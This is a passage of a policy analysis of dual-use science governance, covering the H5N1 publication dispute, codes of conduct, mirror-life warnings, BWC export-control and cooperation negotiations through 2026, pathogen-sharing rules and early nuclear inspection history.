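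The researchers extended their 60-day pause to about a year, ending it in January 2013. This is decent evidence that a small and visible group will restrain itself under pressure. The attempt to restrict publication went much worse, partly because the government never built a working system for sharing the details with only some readers. Once a paper was written, the board could choose only between full publication and a redaction nobody knew how to administer.

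### A licence to publish

Fouchier also needed an export licence from his own government. Dutch officials decided that sending his manuscript to an American journal would be an export of controlled technology under EU rules. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to contest the licence requirement. The EU rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain, and the center thought that a paper on how a virus spreads was plainly basic research. A Dutch district court disagreed in September 2013, finding that the work had a practical aim and that the methods were new and so not yet public. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether such a paper needs a licence.

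Fouchier worked in Rotterdam with American funding and a virus from Indonesia, and he wanted to publish in a journal based in Washington. The American government could put pressure on the journals and on scientists it funded, and the Dutch government could refuse an export licence for the paper, but neither controlled every step from funding to publication. If the Dutch had refused the licence, Kawaoka's paper would still have appeared in *Nature*, and readers everywhere would have learned one way to make the virus spread between ferrets.

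National controls on publication can delay an article more easily than they can keep knowledge secret. They are most useful while only one laboratory has the result, and that period tends to be short. They also worry countries that depend on foreign journals, because those countries have no say when another government decides that a paper is too dangerous to send abroad.

### Three texts on responsible science

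International bodies have since tried to set out how scientists should act responsibly. Chemists produced the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 with help from the OPCW. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for biologists followed in 2021, and in 2022 the WHO published a longer framework for the responsible use of the life sciences.

| Text | Authors | Addressees | Content | Signs of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
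| Hague, 2015 | About 30 specialists from more than 20 countries, with OPCW support | Chemists and their professional bodies | Peaceful use, safety, teaching, accountability | The American Chemical Society drew on it for a global code in 2016 |
| Tianjin, 2021 | Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership | Scientists, institutions and governments | Ten short principles | Endorsements by academies and some governments |
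| WHO, 2022 | WHO staff and outside experts | Governments, funders, publishers, institutions and scientists | Advice on building a system of oversight, with checklists | A standing WHO advisory group works on the subject |

The Hague and Tianjin texts and the WHO framework are all non-binding. The first two are source material for universities and learned societies writing their own codes. The WHO framework is closer to a manual for health or science ministries, and covers accidents and laboratory security as well as misuse.

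The Tianjin text grew out of a proposal that China and Pakistan made to BWC members in 2016. The Chinese university, the American one and the InterAcademy Partnership then rewrote it with scientists from four continents, according to China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022). The Partnership later endorsed the text, but its endorsement carries less weight because it had helped to write it. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the text in Geneva in September 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* linked the launch to China's wish for a larger role in biosecurity while it was quarrelling with the United States over the origins of Covid-19.

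It defines "scientists" broadly enough to include people who fund, teach, manage or publish research. All of them should obey the law, look for security risks at every stage of a project, and take regular ethics training. When publishing, scientists and journals should "strike a balance" between "maximizing benefits and minimizing harm". This advice is too general to settle a dispute. Keim and Fouchier could each have quoted it in 2012 to support his own side, because it gives no way to weigh benefits against harms and doesn't say who decides when scientists disagree.

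Vague wording allowed scientists from rival countries to agree on a text, and each institution can add its own details. A university might, for instance, require a second reader for any paper on how a virus spreads, or name an officer whom a worried student can approach. It is unclear whether the Tianjin guidelines have led many universities to do this. A *Co-Chairs' Summary* (2025) of a meeting between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorses the guidelines as "a practical model", but this political support doesn't show that laboratories use them.

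The evidence is thin for the other two texts as well. The Hague text influenced the American Chemical Society's code, and the WHO has an advisory group on dual-use research, chaired by Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the paper by Saric and colleagues. Neither fact shows that a scientist changed an experiment. Some of this evidence can't be collected, since a researcher who quietly drops a bad idea leaves no record. But a funder could count how many proposals its reviewers altered on security grounds before and after it adopted a code. That count would be more informative to other funders than another endorsement.

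### One sentence in the draft report

China and Pakistan, with Brazil as co-sponsor, asked the 2022 BWC review conference to "endorse" the Tianjin guidelines. The conference did not, and the proposal moved to the Working Group. By October 2025 the proposed wording was weaker, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have had members "welcome" the guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use".

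By August 2026 the draft sentence on the guidelines used the verb "acknowledge", but delegates still could not agree on it. The United States proposed deleting the whole sentence. CBW Events paraphrased Russia as "tangentially opposed" to the American position, which presumably means that Russia wanted to keep some mention of the guidelines. Iran suggested that members should only "take note" of them. China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

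| Verb | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Endorse | Proposal by China and Pakistan, 2022 |
| Welcome | Chair's draft, October 2025 |
| Acknowledge | Draft under discussion, August 2026 |
| Take note of | Iran's suggestion, August 2026 |

The choice of verb would change little in practice. Any laboratory can already use the guidelines, and a separate paragraph of the 2025 draft encouraged states to develop voluntary codes without naming Tianjin. The United States probably did not object to the guidelines' contents, since an American university helped write them. A more plausible reason is that the sentence would credit China in a treaty document with setting a global standard, but this is a guess, because CBW Events does not record the American reasoning. Iran's suggestion is harder to explain, because it would have weakened a text that China wanted.

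Under the consensus rule, any one of these states can block the sentence or hold up the report over it. The dispute is a poor sign for harder subjects, because the guidelines cost nothing, are voluntary, and scientists on both sides of the rivalry helped write them. However, a sentence with so little at stake is also useful in bargaining. In the last days, China could drop it, or the United States could accept it, in return for something it wants more. The December session is the last chance for either concession.

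### Mirror life

The H5N1 dispute began after the viruses had been made. The warning against mirror life is a better test of whether scientists can hold back from dangerous work before anyone is able to do it.

Many molecules in living cells could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules, some of which might be good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. But nobody has come close to making a whole mirror cell.

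In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages, arguing that nobody should try to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to notice a mirror version. The viruses and microbes that attack ordinary bacteria would probably not attack it either. It might then infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to pursue it and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the 38, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells.

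Scientists would give up little by not making mirror bacteria at this stage, because no company sells them and no patients are waiting for them. Such restraint also fills a gap in the law. The BWC bans agents by purpose, so a laboratory that made a mirror bacterium out of curiosity would probably not break the treaty, however dangerous the result.

Scientific bodies have since taken up the warning. Researchers discussed it in February 2025 at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, which, unlike the original, had biological weapons on its agenda. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on the subject that June. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of independent experts, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. These steps have spread the norm beyond the people who first proposed it, but the committee's recommendation does not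 bind governments or laboratories.

The main disagreement now is over where research on mirror life should stop. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror organism remains very remote and that fear of it should not block research on mirror molecules. The hard case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. It could make long mirror proteins for medicine far more easily than chemists can today, but it would also remove one of the obstacles to a mirror cell. Banning only finished organisms might therefore come too late, while banning every useful step toward them would prevent the development of some medicines.

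No one is known to have built a mirror cell since the warning, but this is little evidence that the warning worked, because those who issued it expected the work to take at least ten years. A better test will come when a laboratory is close to making a mirror ribosome and a funder has to decide whether to pay for the last step.

### Who can ignore a code

One objection to codes of conduct is that they bind only people willing to follow them. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos. In 2018, He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. His university dismissed him, but the heaviest penalty came from a Chinese court, which sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

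*Rethinking science diplomacy and global biosecurity* (Namdeo and Zhang, 2024) describes a growing amount of biology done outside conventional institutions, which it calls "science at large". Since 2017, several international groups of amateurs have run their own trials of home-made gene therapy despite warnings from regulators and scientists. Cheaper tools make this easier. Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022. Someone who works outside a university, pays for her own experiments and posts the results online has no academic post to lose and does not need a grant committee or a journal, so she can ignore their objections.

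Most of the amateur work that Namdeo and Zhang describe has peaceful aims, and reading a genome is much easier than building a virus, so none of this shows that the amateurs are dangerous. Namdeo and Zhang want more unofficial diplomacy, in which scientists and others meet outside government channels, so that people beyond the usual institutions help write the rules and have some reason to keep them. They do not conclude that governments should give up on norms.

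Defenders of codes reply that a norm does not have to persuade every scientist if it persuades the people who fund, employ and publish them. The record partly supports this. The NIH turned the Asilomar advice into funding rules, and the H5N1 dispute led the American government to review projects earlier. The InterAcademy Partnership adds that treaties have a similar weakness, since UN agreements often lack enforcement and depend heavily on voluntary compliance, and concludes that scientists and their academies have to take responsibility themselves. Its description of UN agreements fits the BWC, but it does less to support codes, which are also voluntary and can fail for the same reason.

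Journals have also lost some of their power since 2012. Fouchier needed an editor to accept his paper, whereas a biologist today can post a manuscript on a public server within days, as the team that designed bacteriophages with AI did in 2025. The main servers screen for obviously dangerous material, but their screeners spend much less time on a paper than a journal's reviewers. Funders are better placed to enforce a norm because they can ask questions before the experiment starts, but they can do so only for work they fund, which excludes much of industry.

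State weapons programmes are the hardest case, because a scientist in a secret military laboratory gets her salary, equipment and career from the government that wants the weapon, and she may never publish at all. A code might still give her a reason to refuse, or to tell someone outside. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Novichok programme, told the press about it in the early 1990s, and the Russian authorities arrested him.

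## The right to peaceful science and controls on transfers

A government that wants biological weapons can ignore a code of conduct, but it may still need to buy fermenters, growth media or bacterial cultures from foreign companies, whose governments can refuse to license the sale. Vaccine institutes buy many of the same items, and countries that complain of refusals argue that the treaties they joined give them a right to buy such goods.

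### Two promises in one treaty

Article III of the BWC forbids members to transfer the agents, toxins, weapons or equipment that the treaty bans to "any recipient whatsoever", or to help any state or group make or acquire them. Article X gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible peaceful exchange and requires them to make it easier. Members able to do so must also cooperate in developing discoveries that prevent disease. The article's second paragraph requires members to carry out the whole treaty in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.

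Article III concerns weapons and Article X concerns peaceful work, so their texts do not contradict each other. They conflict in practice when an exporter has to guess what a buyer intends. Article X does not specify how much exchange a member must provide or who judges whether a refusal was justified. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of how delegates and experts understand the article, notes that each member therefore works from its own interpretation.

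Past review conferences have supported both sides, so each side can quote them accurately but selectively. According to the BWC Working Group's draft report of October 2025, six conferences told members not to use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. Three of those six also called for "effective national export controls" to ensure that transfers go ahead only for uses the treaty permits.

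Article XI of the CWC contains a similar promise about chemicals, but it also bars members from keeping restrictions on trade with one another that are incompatible with the treaty, even if those restrictions come from another international agreement. Members must review their national trade rules accordingly. Membership also helps buyers, because members may no longer trade the chemicals on the treaty's second schedule with countries outside it.

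The oldest of these promises is Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It describes peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right" of members that keep their pledges not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. *BWC Article X* reports that the Soviet Union's allies proposed similar language for the BWC in 1971, and that non-aligned countries then added a duty to cooperate in developing new discoveries. The BWC's drafters adopted the promise of exchange but not the NPT's international inspections. Those inspections, which NPT members without nuclear weapons accept, give a company selling them reactor parts some independent evidence about the buyer.

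### The suppliers' agreements

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed chemical weapons attacks on Iran during its war with Iraq. Iraq had made its chemical weapons partly from ingredients bought from Western companies. These purchases were often legal, because export rules differed and a buyer refused in one country could try another. The following year, Australia invited other exporting countries to a meeting in Brussels to align their rules. The meeting led to the Australia Group, which now consists of 42 countries and the EU. The group has no treaty and admits new countries only if all members agree. India joined in 2018, but China and Russia are not members.

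The members agree on lists of chemicals, microbes, toxins and production equipment, and each member requires a licence to export anything on them. Listing an item does not ban its export, and each government decides its own cases. A government should also require a licence for an unlisted item if it suspects that the buyer wants the item for a weapon. When a government refuses a licence, it informs the other members in confidence, and they should not approve essentially the same sale without first consulting that government.

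The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods such as electronics, computers, lasers and navigation equipment. It replaced a Cold War committee that Western countries had used to keep technology from the Soviet bloc, although Russia is now one of the arrangement's 42 members. Members tell each other about sales they have refused, but one member may approve a sale that another has refused. For some listed goods, it must then notify the others.

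| | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 42 countries and the EU | 42 countries, including Russia |
| Goods | Chemicals, microbes, toxins and the equipment to produce them | Conventional arms, electronics, computers, lasers and other civil goods with military uses |
| Who licenses a sale | The exporting government | The exporting government |
| After a refusal | Other members consult before approving the same sale | Other members may approve the sale, and in some cases must report it |

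Both groups can change their lists only if every member agrees. This has made new Wassenaar controls hard to adopt since Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia is a member and can block controls meant to keep technology from it. Several members have introduced their own controls instead.

### An order for a fermenter

Suppose a public vaccine institute in a developing country orders a 100-litre fermenter from a company in Germany. A fermenter is a closed vessel that keeps microbes warm and fed while they multiply. The institute wants to grow the bacterium that causes whooping cough, kill it, and use the dead cells in a vaccine. Its country belongs to the BWC but not to the Australia Group.

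The group's list covers fermenters of 20 litres or more that can grow dangerous microbes, so the German company needs a licence. It sends its government a description of the vessel and a signed statement from the institute saying what it will make, where it will keep the fermenter and whether it might resell it. Officials then check that the institute exists and has made vaccines before, and that 100 litres fits the number of doses it plans to produce. They also ask their intelligence services whether the country has a weapons programme, and look for earlier refusals by other members.

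If the answers are satisfactory, licensing officials grant the licence. They may require that the exporting company's engineers install the fermenter and be allowed to return to inspect it. The decision is harder when an institute has a real vaccine programme but shares a campus with a military laboratory, because officials cannot tell from the application form whether the laboratory will use the fermenter too.

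If the officials refuse, Germany notifies the other members. When the institute then tries a Japanese company, Japanese officials consult Germany before they decide. The institute may never learn why it was refused, because an explanation could expose an intelligence source. It could still buy from a company in China, which has its own licensing rules but does not receive the group's notices. The refusal delays the institute by months, whether or not it was honest about making vaccines. If it was lying, German engineers will also never see what it is growing in the fermenter.

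Iraq's biological weapons programme, which UN inspectors pieced together in the 1990s, is the best documented real case. During the 1980s Iraq bought anthrax cultures from an American collection with the approval of American officials. It also imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to feed bacteria, and said it was for hospitals, which used only a small fraction of that amount. In 1988 Iraq ordered large fermenters from a Swiss company, but the company failed to get an export licence. Iraq then moved fermenters from a veterinary vaccine plant to its weapons factory at Al Hakam and used them to grow anthrax.

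The Swiss refusal kept larger equipment out of the programme, but it did not affect the fermenters Iraq already had, which had belonged to a real vaccine plant. An official who approved that earlier sale might have checked everything on the form and found it true.

### The argument for access

In the BWC, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have been among the most persistent critics of transfer controls, often with support from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They argue that members gave up biological weapons in exchange for access to biology. They say exporters deny some members that access for political reasons, which worsens health and slows development in those countries.

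The history only partly supports the idea of an exchange. According to *BWC Article X*, cooperation was not a principal concern when governments drafted the treaty, though it offered something extra to countries that had never considered a weapons programme and so had little to give up. Opponents can add that a ban on biological weapons protects every member, whether or not it buys any equipment. But every member ratified Article X and is therefore bound by it. The stronger objection is that a duty to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" does not entitle a particular buyer to a particular machine, so a government could meet it by training hundreds of scientists and still refuse one sale.

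Critics of the Australia Group reasonably suspect that refusals are selective, since its members are mostly wealthy countries or their allies, and the people they refuse are not represented in the group. Australia's delegate replied in Geneva in August 2026 that refusals focus on the end user, not the country, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. Controls do sometimes inconvenience people in friendly countries, as when the Netherlands made Ron Fouchier apply for a licence to send his bird flu paper to an American journal. Even so, a laboratory's country inevitably affects how officials see it, and a buyer in a state they suspect of making weapons will face harder questions than an identical laboratory in Canada.

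Figures on refusals would help, but the Australia Group does not publish its notices. The EU and the United States publish totals for dual-use exports in general, and outright refusals make up a small share. These totals are of little use for assessing biology, and they exclude sales that never reach an official. A company that expects trouble may not apply for a licence, and a bank may decline to handle a payment from Iran even if the sale is legal.

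Negotiators disagree about how common the problem is. *BWC Article X* draws on interviews with delegates, officials of international organisations and independent experts, conducted between June 2024 and January 2025. Most interviewees supported export controls in principle, including some from non-aligned countries, who said that sellers are more willing to ship when they trust the buyer's safeguards. Several thought the complaints about refusals were exaggerated, but one expert described serious difficulty in obtaining supplies for vaccine research. Both could be right, if refusals are rare worldwide but mostly affect a few countries.

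Cuba developed its own Covid-19 vaccines and gave them to most of its population, so exclusion did not prevent it from building a capable biotechnology industry. However, the American embargo made equipment and ingredients slower and more expensive to obtain, and Cuba ran short of syringes in 2021. For most developing countries, licences are unlikely to be the main obstacle. They lack money, trained staff, reliable electricity or the right to use a patented process, and ending the Australia Group would not change that. The argument that controls cause harm is therefore much stronger for Cuba and Iran than for the many other countries on whose behalf Cuban and Iranian diplomats make it.

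### The argument for restriction

Exporting governments cannot see a buyer's intentions. Iraq's vaccine plant was a real vaccine plant, so its appearance could not reveal what else the government intended to do with it. The same uncertainty applies to laboratories in exporting countries. The Soviet Union ran its secret weapons programme while it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. If uncertainty alone justified refusal, governments would have to refuse everyone. In practice they rely on a country's record, its openness and its relations with the exporter, the last of which has more to do with politics than with biology.

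Supplier states also argue that they cannot take a transfer back. Once a fermenter has crossed the border, the seller has no power over its new owner. A bacterial culture can be used to grow any number of others, and knowledge is even harder to recover. This is a good reason to be cautious with a first sale, but refusing a sale can also have effects that cannot be undone. A buyer who cannot get a German fermenter may learn to build one and no longer depend on a supplier. Children may also catch whooping cough while officials consider a licence. For common equipment with many makers, refusing probably only delays the buyer, and that delay has to be worth more than the vaccines lost in the meantime.

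The last part of the argument is that each state is responsible for its own exports. Article III makes each member answerable for what it sends abroad, and in 2004 UN Security Council resolution 1540 required every state to control exports that could help someone acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that gave an international committee the power to approve its exports would still be blamed if the committee was wrong. This is a strong argument against letting other states overrule a refusal to export, but a much weaker argument against requiring the government to explain its refusal, since a court or a tax office can be responsible for its decisions and still give reasons for them.

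Exporters cannot always explain why they refuse a licence, because some refusals rest on secret information, but they could publish far more than they do. They could release yearly figures on biological equipment licences, showing the buyer's country, the type of equipment, the outcome and the time taken, without exposing intelligence sources. These figures would show whether Cuban vaccine institutes are refused more often or wait longer than comparable institutes elsewhere. Exporters who think the complaints are exaggerated would gain as much from publication as the countries that complain.

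### The vote on peaceful uses

China took the dispute to the UN General Assembly in 2021. The assembly's disarmament committee approved China's draft resolution by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 61 Texts*. Switzerland voted against it because it thought the draft wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export control groups. Brazil, which belongs to neither the Australia Group nor Wassenaar, abstained because China had not taken up other delegations' proposals to make the text more balanced. China's delegate complained that the United States had been urging members to vote no.

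On 24 December the full UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. More governments opposed it or abstained than supported it, but abstentions do not count against a resolution. The vote shows that dissatisfaction with transfer controls extends well beyond Cuba and Iran, but that many governments outside the groups would not endorse China's version of the complaint.

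The 2021 resolution led to a 78-page UN report of the views of governments on both sides, including the United States and Venezuela. The assembly adopted further resolutions in December 2022 and December 2024. *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the aim as advancing non-proliferation and peaceful uses together. The wording of the UN General Assembly resolution of the same title (2024) is less even-handed. It accepts that nobody should abuse peaceful uses to spread weapons, but it notes with concern "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to developing countries and criticises attempts to impose sanctions through control groups.

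The 2024 text also extends the right to more states. Article X gives the right of exchange to BWC members, whereas the resolution recognises an "inalienable right of all States". Read literally, this would include states that had refused to join any of the weapons treaties. It is an odd addition for countries that describe access as their reward for giving up weapons, because a state could claim the reward without giving up any.

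China weakens its case against export controls by using them itself. It passed a general export control law in 2020 and has since restricted sales of gallium, germanium and rare earth metals, which other countries need for electronics. This record suggests that states object to export controls mainly when they are the buyer, although a government may object to controls in one field and use them in another.

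General Assembly resolutions do not bind exporters, and none of the three has obliged any government to approve a sale. They keep the subject under discussion and give delegates language to quote in other forums. The 2024 resolution invited governments to consider drawing up guiding principles and put the subject on the agenda of the assembly session that opened in September 2026.

### The cooperation mechanism

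The BWC talks are where the access argument could change an institution. During the protocol negotiations of the 1990s, non-aligned countries wanted a committee to assess how well members carried out Article X, and some members wanted a body to settle disputes about refused transfers. *BWC Article X* lists export controls among the most divisive subjects in those talks. The cooperation mechanism now under negotiation is a more modest successor to the proposed committee.

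Under the draft, an advisory group open to all members would approve a programme of projects and discuss problems with cooperation in general. A steering group of 20 to 25 members would manage the projects, and a trust fund would pay for them. This would improve on the present arrangements. Since 2011, members have had an online database for matching offers of help with requests, but in 2024 it held 76 requests and only 30 offers. The 2011 review conference also encouraged members to report regularly on their cooperation, but *BWC Article X* found that only 12 had done so, along with the EU and one other group of donors.

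#### Refused transfers

On 18 August 2026 delegates reached a draft paragraph under which the mechanism would "consider and assess denials" of transfers and recommend ways to prevent such denials. Australia asked to delete it, and the United States and Japan agreed. One delegate, apparently Canada's, said that the BWC "is not an export control regime". The Netherlands could accept a general discussion of obstacles as long as the mechanism did not examine denials.

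Cuba, Niger, Venezuela, Togo, Belarus and Iran wanted to keep the paragraph. Iran's delegate said that cooperation could not be full and effective if nobody considered export refusals, and Belarus did not think that considering them would infringe anyone's sovereignty. Belarus's argument is stronger than it sounds, because an exporter could ignore the recommendation of a body that assessed its refusal. But the exporter would have to defend its decision in front of the government it suspects, and would look guilty if it stayed silent, even though the decision may rest on secret intelligence.

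#### Sanctions

Cuba, Iran and their supporters use the term "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions that a country imposes without Security Council approval. These sanctions are meant to put pressure on a government, whereas an export licensing officer is supposed to assess the risk of a single sale. The effect on a laboratory waiting for a spare part can be the same. CBW Events called these sanctions probably the most challenging subject left in the talks.

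The chair asked India and Norway to find a compromise, and they brought one to the full meeting on 20 August. India is a useful mediator because it belongs to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the Australia Group. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the two countries borrowed as much wording as they could from earlier BWC conferences and the CWC. Their text would let the advisory group discuss opportunities and obstacles, receive voluntary national reports, look for ways around difficulties and produce a factual report. The text avoided any judgement on particular refusals or sanctions.

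India's delegate asked the others to separate what they needed from what they would like. Delegates first discussed individual words, with Australia preferring "challenges" to "obstacles" and Cuba wanting both. The text also called on members to keep their national rules on transfers consistent with the convention, and the United States proposed adding that such rules "are important to prevent the proliferation of biological weapons". China then wanted the call for consistency to mention Article X specifically. The chair, Ambassador Meyer, asked how a rule could be consistent with the whole treaty but not with one of its articles, and cautioned delegates against overloading the text with additions.

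His logic was sound, but the Chinese delegate was not really making a logical point. Each side wanted future readers to see its own article, and with it either a duty to share or a duty to control. By the next day, the mediators had rewritten a paragraph about restrictions on transfers to recall what earlier conferences had said, and delegates had agreed on all but one of its two sub-paragraphs.

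India also reported a provisional understanding on the advisory group's work between the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. Countries on both sides then sought changes in the full meeting. According to the United Nations transcript for 21 August, the draft said the group "should" produce its factual report. The United States asked to change this to "may", with Germany's support, and Iran asked for "will". The United States was also not ready to approve the text as a whole.

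The India and Norway text gives importing countries less than they asked for, because nobody would rule on refused transfers. They would still get a regular place to describe their difficulties and a written record of them, which is more than they have now. If that record showed the same kind of refusal year after year, exporters would find it harder to dismiss the complaints as anecdotes.

#### The trust fund

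Delegations disagreed unexpectedly over who could contribute to the fund. India recalled that members' compulsory dues were originally supposed to finance it, and that negotiators had switched to voluntary contributions to try to reach consensus. The draft then allowed contributions from outside the membership, including the EU, UN agencies, foundations, universities and companies. In the debate on 18 August, only the United States objected. Its delegate warned of outside pressure and conflicts of interest, and found it strange that other delegations were so pleased to take money from corporations worth billions.

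The concern is fair, because a company could pay for training that teaches people to use the fermenters it sells. But the draft already let members approve each outside donor through a silence procedure, in which a gift goes ahead only if no member objects in writing. The United States could therefore have blocked any company it distrusted. The American proposal would also have excluded the EU, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to give money if the EU could not. According to CBW Events, the American position appeared to reflect a change of national policy.

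Delegates also disagreed about who could attend the steering group's meetings. France wanted other members and donors to be able to watch, speak and send written comments. South Korea, Sweden and Australia feared this would turn a small working body into another general debate, and Russia complained that donors would be buying seats. Samoa replied that small states could not always afford to serve on the group and needed another way to defend their projects. When France offered to drop the right to speak, Australia said it could probably accept the proposal.

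Canada and South Africa, which led the small group on the fund, reported on the last day that they had found no consensus and would keep consulting before the final session in December. The fund may matter more to most developing countries than the wording on sanctions, because they need training and equipment, which a mechanism could not provide without funding, however good its language on access.

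### Who owns a virus

In the dispute over flu viruses, developing countries had material that richer countries wanted. Since 1952, laboratories around the world had sent samples to a network run by the WHO, which used them to track changes in the virus and choose strains for vaccines. Countries received no payment for the samples and no promise about what companies would do with them.

Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample of H5N1 bird flu. Indonesia had more human deaths from the virus than any other country at the time, but it probably could not afford the vaccine or get it in time during a pandemic. The country stopped sending samples, and in 2007 it asked for guaranteed access to vaccines before it would resume. Supari appealed to the principle that a country has sovereign rights over its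 own biological resources, which the Convention on Biological Diversity had recognised in 1992.

Her critics answered that viruses cross borders and that a delay in spotting a dangerous mutation could lead to deaths everywhere, including in Indonesia. They were right about the danger, but governments that refuse export licences also put their own judgement of national interest ahead of other countries' need for biological material, and they too call this sovereignty. Indonesia's virus samples were one of the few things a developing country could withhold that a rich country could not easily buy elsewhere.

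The refusal worked, though slowly. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, wealthy countries had already reserved most of the early vaccine, which made Indonesia's fears look well founded. In May 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the WHO defended later that year in the dispute over the bird flu papers. Under it, vaccine companies that receive samples of potential pandemic viruses sign contracts with the WHO. They choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least a tenth of the vaccine they make in a pandemic or reserving it at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO network also contribute to its costs, with a yearly target of 28 million dollars.

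The framework improves on Article X by specifying in a contract what a company owes. No flu pandemic has yet tested the vaccine promises, and governments may be tempted to keep doses at home when one comes. The framework also excludes seasonal flu and every other disease, so it was of no use for Covid-19, when poorer countries again waited behind richer ones for vaccines.

WHO members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It provides for a pathogen access and benefit-sharing system, under which participating companies would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic. Companies would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. Governments could not agree on the system's details, so they left them to an annex and asked negotiators to finish it in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026.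 Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must ratify the agreement before it comes into force.

Going into 2026, negotiators still disagreed about what a company should promise before it receives a sample, and whether it should owe anything outside a pandemic, such as a licence for factories in Africa to make the product. Many developing countries wanted standard contracts that bind every user. European governments worried that heavy obligations would slow research and deter companies. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so a system for sharing vaccines may not directly bind a country that is home to some of the largest producers.

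Genetic sequences are even harder to control, because a laboratory can often make a vaccine from a downloaded sequence without receiving a sample, and many public databases do not ask users who they are. Developing countries want users to register so that a profitable vaccine can be traced to the country that supplied the data. Many scientists fear that registration would hinder the quick, open exchange that helped them develop Covid-19 vaccines within a year. Registration would also let database managers see who had downloaded the sequence of a dangerous virus, which specialists in biological weapons have wanted to know.

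## Access in exchange for inspection

A government that doubts a buyer's intentions can refuse to sell a technology, or it can sell on condition that inspectors may later check how it is used. The buyer gives up some privacy in return for the technology, and inspections give the seller evidence so that it doesn't have to rely on a promise. Governments first tried to build an international system on this exchange for nuclear energy, and people who want a similar system for biology or AI still borrow from that attempt.

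### Reactors

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could produce material for a bomb. It would license and inspect less dangerous work, and help countries use nuclear energy. Once these controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

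Baruch had taken most of this from a report by advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspection alone would fail because a plant makes plutonium in much the same way for a power station as for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess each government's intentions. If the authority alone could run such plants, any plant under a government's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. This was an ingenious answer to the problem of dual use, but it required governments to hand over a whole industry.

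The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and discuss controls later, which would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The American timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union also rejected Baruch's demand that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

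President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Governments would keep their plants and weapons but give some nuclear material to a new agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It never became the large fuel supplier Eisenhower had described, because exporters preferred to deal with buyers directly. Inspection became a much bigger part of its job. IAEA inspectors compare an operator's records with the material they measure on site, put seals on containers and install cameras. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb and use that figure to judge whether a discrepancy is large enough to matter.

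Canada had already agreed by then to supply India with a research reactor, known as CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to send inspectors. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from its used fuel, and on 18 May 1974 they set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The term was more plausible then than it is today, because American and Soviet engineers had also tried using nuclear explosions to dig and mine. But the same device could also be used as a weapon, and Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach of their agreement. The test did not violate the NPT, which India had not joined.

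Canada stopped its nuclear aid within days. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began to meet in London the following year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to sell listed items only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspection of them. In 1978 the United States required most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, including those built without American help. The whole group adopted this rule in 1992.

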